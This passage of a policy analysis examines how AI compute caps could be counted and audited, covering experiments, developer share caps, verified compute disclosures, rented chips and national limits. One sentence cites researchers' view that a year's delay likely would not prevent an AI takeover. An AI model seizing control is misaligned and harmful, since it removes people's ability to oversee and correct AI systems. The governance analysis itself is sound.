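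The third option is to count only the experiments whose results the developer used. This would include Gnani.AI's trial on 120 billion tokens, which helped the company choose the language mix for Evon, but not a run that crashed and yielded no useful information. However, negative results are useful too. In the five-run example, the developer needed all five runs to identify the best one, so "used" should include all of them. If "used" covers only weights and data, this option amounts to the exclusion rule.

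Aguirre's causal definition of a model's compute comes close to this third option. It would clearly count a sweep run by a program that then sets the learning rate automatically. If an engineer reads the same results and sets the learning rate by hand, the sweep might not count, because Aguirre stops tracing at significant human input. The two sweeps use the same compute and lead to the same model, so a drafter would have to make the rule treat them alike. This will matter more as AI systems take over the tuning.

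### Would counting experiments slow progress?

Another reason some supporters of a cap might want to include experiments is that this might slow the search for better algorithms, which let developers do more with each operation. To test this idea, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. They include the transformer (the standard design for language models) and methods for dividing a model among many chips. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper.

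Many were cheap. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount, often because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to show that it still worked. The most expensive, a method for predicting several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³. Counting the entries in Barnett's list shows how many would have fitted under various caps:

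| Cap on the experiments behind one innovation | All 36 innovations | The eight from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 | 0 |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 | 8 |

A cap at the level of the draft treaties would not have ruled out any of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied, and limiting researchers to eight H100s would still have left about half of them possible. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

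A monthly allowance would be looser than the table suggests, because researchers can spread an experiment over time. A team allowed 10²¹ FLOP per month could use 1.2 × 10²² FLOP on one experiment over a year, enough for any one of 25 of the innovations.

The right-hand column looks more promising for supporters of a cap. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold per year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress. But researchers ran these past experiments when compute was fairly plentiful. Under a cap, they would probably use smaller models and stop unpromising trials sooner.

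Barnett's figures may also be too low. They cover only what researchers reported in successful papers, so they leave out earlier failures and most of the later work to confirm that a method works at full size. They also leave out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The amount of compute left out may be enormous. All 36 innovations together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final runs, which would buy about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 20% utilisation, roughly a thousand times as much. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that inventing a method takes little compute and that most exploratory compute goes into unsuccessful ideas, tuning, data and large-scale tests.

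If so, counting experiments would mainly make it harder to turn known ideas into a strong model, which could still slow a leading developer considerably. To restrict the invention of new ideas, the cap would have to be around 10²¹ FLOP. A single server with eight H100s can perform that much computation in under four days at 40% utilisation, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary university laboratories. Barnett suggests combining compute caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

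### The costs of counting

If every experiment uses up the allowance, developers will drop the ones that contribute least to the product, which are likely to include safety research. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for national-security dangers or training it to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check, because companies have an incentive to present ordinary improvements as safety work ("safetywashing"). Research that makes a model both safer and more useful would still count towards the cap, but it is difficult to distinguish from research that only reduces risks.

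Replication would suffer as well. Careful researchers repeat an experiment with several random starting points to check that the result isn't due to chance. If each repetition counts, a team close to its cap will train only once and skip this check. Casper and colleagues' exemption wouldn't cover the repetitions unless the experiment was about safety.

Counting failed runs also penalises developers for bad luck. Suppose a run planned for 9 × 10²³ FLOP fails halfway and leaves no usable checkpoint. Starting again brings the total to 1.35 × 10²⁴, so the developer must either break the cap or give up the model. A cautious developer would plan a smaller run and keep some of its allowance in reserve. The rule would probably be hardest on newcomers, who have less experience of keeping large runs stable.

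Counting experiments would also unfairly favor developers that learn from others. A company that discovers a good method uses compute on failed attempts that a company reading about the method can avoid. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments and to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying seems to save only part of the cost.

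Developers have a reason to relabel their work under either rule. They could describe large runs as experiments if experiments don't count, or describe experiments as something else, such as safety work or serving customers, if they do. A claim to be serving customers can be hard to disprove for reinforcement learning, where the model spends most of its time writing practice answers. Writing these answers took 87% of the energy used in the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model's separate post-training, and Morrison and colleagues describe it as functionally identical to running a finished model for users.

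Counting everything is easier to verify, because an inspector who needs only the total can read it from the chip logs, whereas excluding failed runs means checking what each run was for. Erben and colleagues note that estimates based on hardware usually capture all computation, whatever its purpose. Casper and colleagues would set a separate limit on cost, since an invoice for outside services is easy to audit even when the number of operations is unknown. Morrison and colleagues' figures show that a developer can keep detailed records of a complicated project.

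A minimum size would avoid much of the harm. A regulator could count every run above 10²³ FLOP that a developer trained as a candidate for the same model, whether or not it kept the result, and ignore smaller experiments. This rule would count all five runs in the example but exclude the published experiments behind 29 of Barnett's 36 innovations, along with most university research and repeated small trials. The regulator could also exempt compute lost to a documented hardware fault, if inspectors saw the fault reports at the time. A developer could still run a hundred trials of 9 × 10²² FLOP each without using any of its allowance. But each would be less than a tenth the size of a run at the cap, and small trials are a less reliable guide to how a full-sized model will turn out.

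## How would a cap on a developer's total compute work?

Under a cap on a developer's total compute, it doesn't matter where one training run or model ends and the next begins. The cap counts all the compute a company uses for research, including work other than final training runs, which accounted for roughly 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

The reasoning is that a company's progress comes from its research effort as a whole. Researchers think of ways to improve algorithms and data, and compute shows which of them work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

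software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means the combined work of people and AI agents. If labour stays the same, halving research compute slows software progress by about 27%, whichever runs the company gives up, though the exact exponents are a modelling choice. Tadepalli applies the idea to Anthropic. METR, an evaluation organisation, attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in research there to AI. After allowing for growth in Anthropic's research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% and argues that this favours rules restricting research compute.

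Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives another reason to limit research as a whole. If regulators only delay large training runs, researchers keep finding better methods, which accumulate unused. Progress could jump as soon as regulators approved a run, and a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime. A limit on all research compute would also slow this accumulation, although Barnett's figures suggest that many new methods need too little compute for such a limit to stop them.

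### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI law should apply to large developers rather than particular models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The threshold triggers duties rather than setting a cap, but much of their argument is about which unit to regulate.

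They point out that compute thresholds for individual models can miss capable ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took less compute than the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's SB 1047. It can also be unclear what compute to count toward a model. If a developer uses a very large model to discover a better design, and then trains a small model with that design, does the large model's compute count toward the small one? A cap on the developer's total compute avoids this question because it counts the compute used for both.

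Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or run dozens of small models together as a system more capable than any of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. The United States regulates many financial firms by their size and other characteristics, but approves medicines one product at a time.

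This argument is weaker for a cap than for a trigger. The $1 billion figure only has to separate the five to ten leading American companies from everyone else, so a rough count is enough. A cap on research compute requires a precise count, which would bring back many of the questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid, this time about what counts as research and which chips belong to which developer. A limit in dollars would also loosen as chips got cheaper, so a cap would have to be set in operations or chip time.

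In the debate over California's rules, two lawyers, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), had already argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* for compute thresholds on models instead, combined with other measures. They think the special challenges of advanced models come from the models themselves and not from their developers, who vary considerably. They also note that, for any fixed amount of compute per answer, a model with more training compute tends to do better, which partly answers the point about o1-mini.

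*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the working group's final report, warns that a threshold based on a company's overall size could include huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids this by counting only spending on AI research, but someone then has to separate that spending from the company's other spending.

Legislators have mixed the two approaches. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Developers that make less than $500 million have lighter reporting duties, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on one model, according to the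 Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. None of these measures limits how much compute a company may use.

### Three ways to set the limit

A cap on a developer could be a fixed total that never resets. This has the same flaw as an undiscounted lineage cap. The compute a developer has used can only grow, so every developer would eventually have to stop training.

A limit that resets each accounting period lets a developer keep using compute indefinitely at a steady rate. Under a calendar-year limit, a developer could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January, putting both into a single large run. A rolling limit, which always counts the previous twelve months, would prevent this.

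A share cap limits the proportion of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. It adjusts to companies of different sizes, and a regulator doesn't need to choose a number of operations. The accounting period also affects how long a company can use all its chips for research. If the limit is 15% averaged over a year, the company could do this for 55 days and serve customers for the rest of the year. If the limit is 15% in every two-week period, it could do this for only about two days at a time.

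The main weakness of a share cap is that it allows more research compute as the company acquires more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If OpenAI had given 66% of its chips to capability research at the end of 2024, that would have been about 253,000 H100 equivalents. A 15% cap a year later would have allowed 261,000, slightly more compute even though the share had fallen by more than three-quarters.

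If the fleet grows at a constant rate, a share cap puts research compute behind schedule by a fixed length of time:

delay = ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% would delay growth in research compute by just under a year if the fleet grew at OpenAI's rate of about 4.5-fold a year. If the fleet only doubled each year, the delay would be a little over two years. After that, research compute would grow as fast as before. To hold it level in a fleet growing 4.5-fold a year, the regulator would have to lower the 15% limit to 3.3% after one year and 0.7% after two.

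A share cap might help a company's fleet of chips grow, since moving chips from research to customers may earn the company more money to buy new ones. A fixed number of operations per year avoids this, but the limit would shrink every year relative to a growing company's size, so developers would resist it more.

### From minimum shares to audited disclosures

The most detailed proposals for share caps come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The proposals came after a July 2026 open letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development.

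In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable. Raising the customer minimum to 100% would amount to a pause.

To enforce the safety minimum, the company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects are a bit of both. But a developer that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the research and share the benefits with every competitor. Companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant. The group would therefore start with a minimum of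 about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could prove where its compute went. The group calls this "verified compute allocation disclosures". It has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). For research jobs, the log includes the owner, the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For customer use, it includes the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the conversation.
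2. **Sorting.** The company converts different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers then classify each job according to whether it contributes to capabilities. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, the conversion rates and the likely error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as not contributing to capabilities.
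4. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't add to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
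| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count together, so the capability share falls from 66% to 20%. The company keeps all its chips and uses far more of them for customers.

The random sample in the third step is a fairly strong check on large misclassifications. The company would select each project with probability proportional to its compute. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute was capability research, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects came from that tenth would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% was misclassified, the chance would be 45% per report. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as capability research from the company's own description.

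GPU-hours also measure chip time rather than operations. A chip does three times as much arithmetic in an hour at 60% utilisation as in an hour at 20%, but both hours count the same. A developer under this kind of cap would have a strong reason to run its research more efficiently, because the extra arithmetic would not add to its recorded total.

Lifland argues that almost any slowdown needs these disclosures, whatever it restricts. For example, if a rule requires approval for large training runs, auditors must know that no such run is happening on chips they can't inspect. They have to check both the company's inventory of chips and what each chip is doing, because even a perfect breakdown of how 90% of the chips are used wouldn't show what the other 10% are doing.

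### A year's delay and a 6% error

In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean a period when AI systems do the research themselves and capabilities rise extremely fast. They call the estimate rough, say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

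The formula for share caps also gives a delay of about a year for OpenAI's recent growth, but that is the delay before a company reaches a certain amount of research compute, while Larsen and Dean estimate the delay before AI reaches a certain level of ability. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute from 66% to 15% of the fleet would roughly halve software progress if labour stayed the same. But AI agents also run on research compute. If they did nearly all the labour and their work fell in proportion, progress would fall to less than a quarter of what it was. The delay therefore depends heavily on how much of the research AI is doing when the cap begins.

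The August proposal had modelled its own shares with different assumptions. It started them only when AI could fully automate software engineering, and it assumed that the 25% for safety would help capabilities as much as another 5% of direct research. The group acknowledged that a constant share gains most of its extra time early, when models are less capable, but it would prefer that time later, when AI is more dangerous and can also help more.

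Another possible rule is a deployment lag, which would let companies use only models at least a certain number of months old for their own research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean judge the share cap similarly good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since the cap slows research immediately while the lag has more effect in the long run.

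An economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) casts some doubt on the need to take compute from capability research, because extra safety compute could come from the compute used to serve customers. In one version of the model, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works. The model also limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it doesn't test an open-ended slowdown.

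Dean and Larsen think their basic audit method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

How good that is depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means 6% of the capability figure, a company that appears to be at the 15% cap might actually be at 15.9%, which hardly matters. If it means six percentage points of the whole fleet, the company might be at 21%, with 40% more research compute than the rule allows. In a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, six points would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents. Running for a year at 20% utilisation, they could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, enough to train 650 models at the draft treaties' limit of 10²⁴. An audit with that much error could be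 acceptable for slowing a company down, but it couldn't enforce a limit on individual models.

### A limit that waits for evidence

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also proposed moving compute away from automated AI research, but only under certain conditions. The government would first specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers and building applications, or to research that makes further automation safer.

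IFP does not claim that the current degree of automation justifies such measures. In August, it found limited evidence that AI was speeding up AI progress in general. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is evidence of a speed-up at one company, but Tadepalli's objection shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for that speed-up. If the threshold applied to acceleration caused by AI, Anthropic could exceed it under METR's attribution but not under Tadepalli's.

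The two proposals also differ on disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to report their compute in financial filings or another channel where misreporting carries real penalties, and eventually want this reporting written into law. IFP would like companies to publish how they divide their compute, but recommends against requiring it. It would reserve legal requirements for information about managing risk, such as incident reports.

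The strongest argument for IFP's version is that slowing research means giving up some new medicines and economic growth, and a conditional rule slows research only when there is a specific reason. But Lifland points out that even a conditional rule needs a way to restrict research when a company fails the condition, and auditors can't set that up quickly. If automated research can speed up within weeks, a government that starts collecting compute records only after a company crosses the threshold may be too late. IFP partly accepts this, since it would have the government write guidelines and test verification technology in advance.

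### Who belongs to the developer group?

An auditor's first task is to decide which organisations to count as one developer. A company with an annual compute cap could set up a subsidiary with its own allowance, or pay a contractor to run experiments. Emissions reporting raises similar questions about company boundaries.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think existing law can deal with a developer that splits itself into several companies to avoid the cap. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owner. Bankruptcy courts can pool the debts and assets of related companies, labour law can treat closely linked firms as a single employer, and banking rules take account of who controls whom. They expect attempts to split up a developer to be particularly obvious because there are so few leading ones.

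Grouping companies by ownership is probably right for subsidiaries, but it works poorly for partnerships. If a cloud company owned large stakes in two rival developers, a strict ownership test could put all three in one group, although the rivals share no research. The same test would leave out a contractor that generated training data for one developer all year but had no ownership link to it. Casper and colleagues' rule for formal partnerships would cover some of these cases.

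A better definition of the developer group for a compute cap would probably include every organisation under common control, plus any compute that an outside organisation uses on the developer's instructions or mainly for the developer's benefit. Auditors would need ownership records for the first part and, for the second, contracts and invoices, which they would have to compare with the outside organisation's logs.

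### Whose ledger carries rented chips?

The leading developers own few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of theirs from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory receive theirs from their parent companies. Epoch AI avoids double counting by assigning chips to the developer that uses them, so chips that Anthropic rents from Google count as Anthropic's, not Google DeepMind's.

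This works until a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Microsoft has sold access to OpenAI's models this way, using up to about 25% as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Anthropic's models also run on its partners' services, using roughly 10% of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic. Epoch AI counts this compute in the total for Anthropic, which pays for it and records all the revenue. It leaves Microsoft's compute out of the total for OpenAI, which neither paid for it nor recorded all the revenue.

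Whether the regulator counts the partner's chips makes no difference under a fixed limit on research compute, because none of those chips do research. It does matter under a share cap, because the developer's allowance is a percentage of its total. If counting them added 25% to OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, its 15% allowance would rise from 261,000 to 326,000, and it could use 65,000 more for research without any new chips. It seems better to leave the partner's chips out, since the developer often couldn't move them to research anyway.

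The same problem is larger for Google and Meta, which also use AI chips for ordinary business such as recommending advertisements. Epoch AI says it can't cleanly separate this use from frontier AI. If all those chips counted toward the total, 15% might be enough for most of the research their laboratories want to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to include.

The same incentive applies to any chip that isn't doing research, because old chips, idle spares and free services for customers all increase the total and therefore the allowance. A regulator could exclude idle chips and count only the kinds of chip that developers use for research. Larsen and Dean's disclosures at least list idle compute separately, so an auditor could see it grow.

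### What counts as capability research?

Dean and Larsen's broad definition covers any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This includes experiments, making and filtering training data, training better models, and using AI internally to help with any of these. They admit that they can't make the definition precise and that there are many edge cases. They consider this tolerable as long as no internal activity outside the definition can improve capabilities much.

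Several ordinary activities could also advance AI capabilities. Making models more efficient lets a company serve customers with fewer chips, but it also lets every research agent run on fewer chips. Developers can learn what a model is bad at from tests for dangerous abilities. Serving customers is the largest category after the reallocation, and it produces conversations that a company can train on. The August proposal would have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The November version allows training on customer conversations but counts the compute that produced them as capability compute.

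The line between training and use could become much harder to draw if models learn continuously while people use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether all the compute for running such a model should count as training. If it did, a company under a 15% cap could hardly serve its customers, and if it didn't, much of the model's improvement would be outside the cap.

The cap could also miss research done with AI agents bought from another developer. If engineers at one company do their research with a rival's coding agent, the rival records the compute as serving a customer and the engineers' company records none, so neither ledger shows any capability research. Lifland lists this among the things auditors must check. The rule could count this compute toward the buyer's cap, but the seller would have to report which customers are AI developers and how much compute each one used.

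Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but finds them "fairly easy to game". Leicht would use them as one stage in a sequence with safety standards and limits on the speed of progress itself. A share cap depends on measuring both total chip time, which is easy, and the purpose of the work, which is much harder.

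### What happens at a merger or a spin-off?

When companies combine or separate, a fixed limit and a share cap have nearly opposite effects.

| Event | Fixed annual limit per developer | Share cap of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers merge | Two allowances become one | The allowance is 15% of the combined fleet |
| One developer splits in two | One allowance becomes two | The combined allowance stays the same, if the rule covers both parts |

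A fixed limit for each developer discourages mergers and rewards splitting up. The regulator could correct for this by dividing a company's allowance among the companies it splits into, and by letting a merged company keep both allowances until the end of the accounting period. If merged companies kept both allowances permanently, companies might buy small developers just for their allowances.

A share cap gives developers a reason to buy companies that do little research. Under a 15% cap, a developer with a million chips can use 150,000 of them for research. Suppose it already uses all 150,000 and buys a company that has 500,000 chips and uses only 20,000 for research. The combined limit is 225,000 and the two companies use 170,000, so research can grow by 55,000 chips without either company buying more.

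A spin-off is a problem if the new company isn't subject to the rule. The same developer might move its 150,000 research chips into a separate company too small for the regulator to cover. The original company would have 850,000 chips left, none of them used for research, so the rule would let it use 127,500 of them for research. Together the two companies would have 277,500 research chips, compared with a limit of 150,000 before the split. To prevent this, a rule could keep a spun-off company in the developer group for as long as the two exchange models, data or research results.

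When a developer buys another company, it gets models and knowledge that may have taken years of research compute to produce. An annual ledger records only the part of that compute used in the current year, because the accounts for earlier years are closed.

### What the developer's ledger leaves out

A cap on each developer doesn't limit the number of developers. Twenty companies that each spent $900 million a year on AI research would together spend $18 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger would cover none of them. If the companies published their methods, each could build on the others' work. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the leaders. They think such rules would still be necessary for the leaders, but say they have no very good answer for the others.

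The ledger also omits whatever a developer inherits from others, such as the NVIDIA pre-training behind Gnani.AI's model. A new company that downloaded a powerful open-weight model would start with an empty ledger, and could use its entire allowance to improve a model it could never have trained on its own. Distillation has the same effect, since the teacher model's training is recorded in another company's ledger.

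This matters most when only one country has the cap. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A cap on American developers would therefore also slow the developers that learn from them, but it wouldn't limit those developers' compute.

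## How would an annual compute limit on a state work?

An annual limit on a state covers every developer in the country, so many small companies can't each claim a separate allowance. No country has accepted such a limit. The closest equivalents are American limits on other countries' chip imports and a 2026 plan for the United States and China to control AI chips jointly.

### The national ledger

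Accounting for a state's annual compute starts with the hardware formula, chips × peak speed × time × utilisation, applied to all its AI chips. At 40% utilisation, a state with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic), could perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × (3.15 × 10⁷) × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. That is enough for more than a thousand training runs at the draft treaties' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Eighty of the chips could complete one such run in a year.

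The state then deducts the compute it can show it used for something other than training, such as answering users. Scher and Thiergart describe the same reasoning for a single data centre. The operator keeps a register of what its chips were used for, inspectors check the entries, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Unaccounted-for chip time counts as training. If the state in the example had a limit of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP per year, it would have to prove that 76% of its chip time went to other work.

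The deduction should be in chip time, not operations. Suppose half the chips serve users all year at 10% utilisation. They perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and subtracting these would leave 1.1 × 10²⁷ counted as possible training, even though half the chips did no training. Subtracting their chip time instead leaves 6.3 × 10²⁶, the most the other half could have used for training at 40% utilisation.

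A fixed limit would quickly come to cover a much smaller share of a state's computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for autumn 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, and total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a state's limit equalled its whole capacity this year and its capacity kept growing 2.6-fold annually, the state would have to prove that 62% of its chip time went to uses other than training next year, and 85% the year after.

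The chips are also very unevenly spread. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of NVIDIA's. Setting the same limit for every country would therefore constrain the United States long before any other country, while setting limits in proportion to existing chips would preserve the American lead.

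### Limits on chip imports

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that eighteen allies could buy unlimited advanced chips, that China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none, and that each country in the middle tier had a fixed allocation equivalent to 49,901 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim was to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. The second Trump administration suspended the framework before it took effect (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*).

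The allocation covered the period to the end of 2027. A country that used it up in 2025 could import nothing more under it until 2028, but the chips it already had would keep working. At 40% utilisation, 49,901 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. CSIS describes the objective as keeping these countries a generation behind the frontier, which the framework put at 10²⁶ FLOP. A single developer with a country's full allocation could have performed that much computation in about 58 days.

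The framework measured processing performance, so as chips improved, each country's allocation would have covered fewer chips but the same amount of arithmetic. CSIS objects that the allocation would have shrunk, from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 of NVIDIA's B200s or 13,000 of its later GB300s. But only its share of the world's compute would have fallen. The allocation was about 0.3% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If the world total grew 2.6-fold in a year, the same allocation would be 0.13% of it.

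The framework also let each buyer order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these orders didn't count toward the country's allocation. Thirty such buyers could together have imported more than the allocation. A national training limit would have the same problem if it ignored small users.

A later American rule, from January 2026, limited China's purchases of certain chips relative to sales in the United States. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, calculates that China could buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s under it. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so this is about eighteen times a middle-tier country's allocation under the abandoned framework. Because a relative limit grows with the industry, it doesn't become obsolete, but it also allows total compute to keep rising.

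### Whose compute is it?

Chinese companies rent a great deal of compute abroad, so they are a good test of any rule for assigning compute to a state. Tan gives several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has trained AI systems on about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. These arrangements were all legal under American law when Tan wrote in May 2026, although the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would let the government control remote access to chips as it controls exports.

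If a state's limit covers all compute on its territory, INF Tech's training counts towards Indonesia's limit. Inspectors can count chips in a building without knowing who is using them, so this is the easiest rule to check. But a state close to its limit could have its developers train abroad, where they would use the host country's allowance. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, out of a national total of about 3,500.

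Attribution by ownership counts compute toward the home state of whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* uses this method, so its total for China leaves out everything Chinese companies rent offshore. Ownership is also easy to change on paper. A company could sell its data centre to a foreign investor and rent it back, and all the compute would then count toward the investor's country, even though the chips stayed where they were.

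Attributing compute to its user would count both INF Tech's and Tencent's compute toward China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly adds the chips that China can access remotely to those inside the country, for a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Attribution by user best reflects who ends up with the trained model, but it requires knowing who the customers are. Tan warns that shell companies can conceal a customer's owners and that developers can spread their training across several data centres.

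The choice matters even for a single contract. By the conversion CSIS uses, Tencent's 15,000 B200s equal about 34,000 H100s, which could perform 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Under an ownership rule, none of that would count towards China's limit. The choice matters less when the owner and the user are from the same country. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user, so the compute would count as American under either rule.

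A reasonable compromise is to count compute initially against the limit of the state where the chips are located, much as national emissions inventories broadly count emissions by location, and to transfer it to the user's state once both governments confirm the rental contract. Unconfirmed compute would still count against the host's limit, which would give host countries a reason to find out who their customers are. The compromise fails if one of the states is outside the agreement, because a developer could rent chips there without the compute counting against any state's limit.

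### When does the year end?

If a training run lasts from October to March, its compute is divided between two years, because each chip-hour counts toward the year in which it falls. But unless the limit is rolling, a state could combine two years' allowances around New Year, as a developer could. How much it could combine depends on its spare chips. A state with just enough chips to reach its limit in twelve months can't use its allowance any faster, but one with six times as many could use a full allowance in November and December and another in January and February.

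The rule must also specify what happens to unused allowance. If it lapses, states have a reason to use it up each December. If states may carry it forward, which emissions-trading schemes call banking, they can save for a very large run. For example, if a state has a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per year and uses 4 × 10²⁶ in each of the first three years, it could use 2.8 × 10²⁷ in the fourth.

Saved compute also becomes more useful as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI cites, compute saved in the first year can do 27 times as much in the fourth. Discounting the savings at the same rate would cut the 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP carried forward to about 2.9 × 10²⁶. A simpler rule would let states carry over a small share of a year's allowance to the next year only, enough to cover a run delayed by a hardware fault.

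None of these rules stops a model from growing over many years. An annual limit controls how fast a state trains, but the ledger resets each year and the state keeps the weights. A state that used its full 10²⁷ FLOP on the same model every year would have trained it with 10²⁸ FLOP after ten years, without ever breaking the limit. Only a ledger for the model's lineage would record that total.

### Dividing the allowance

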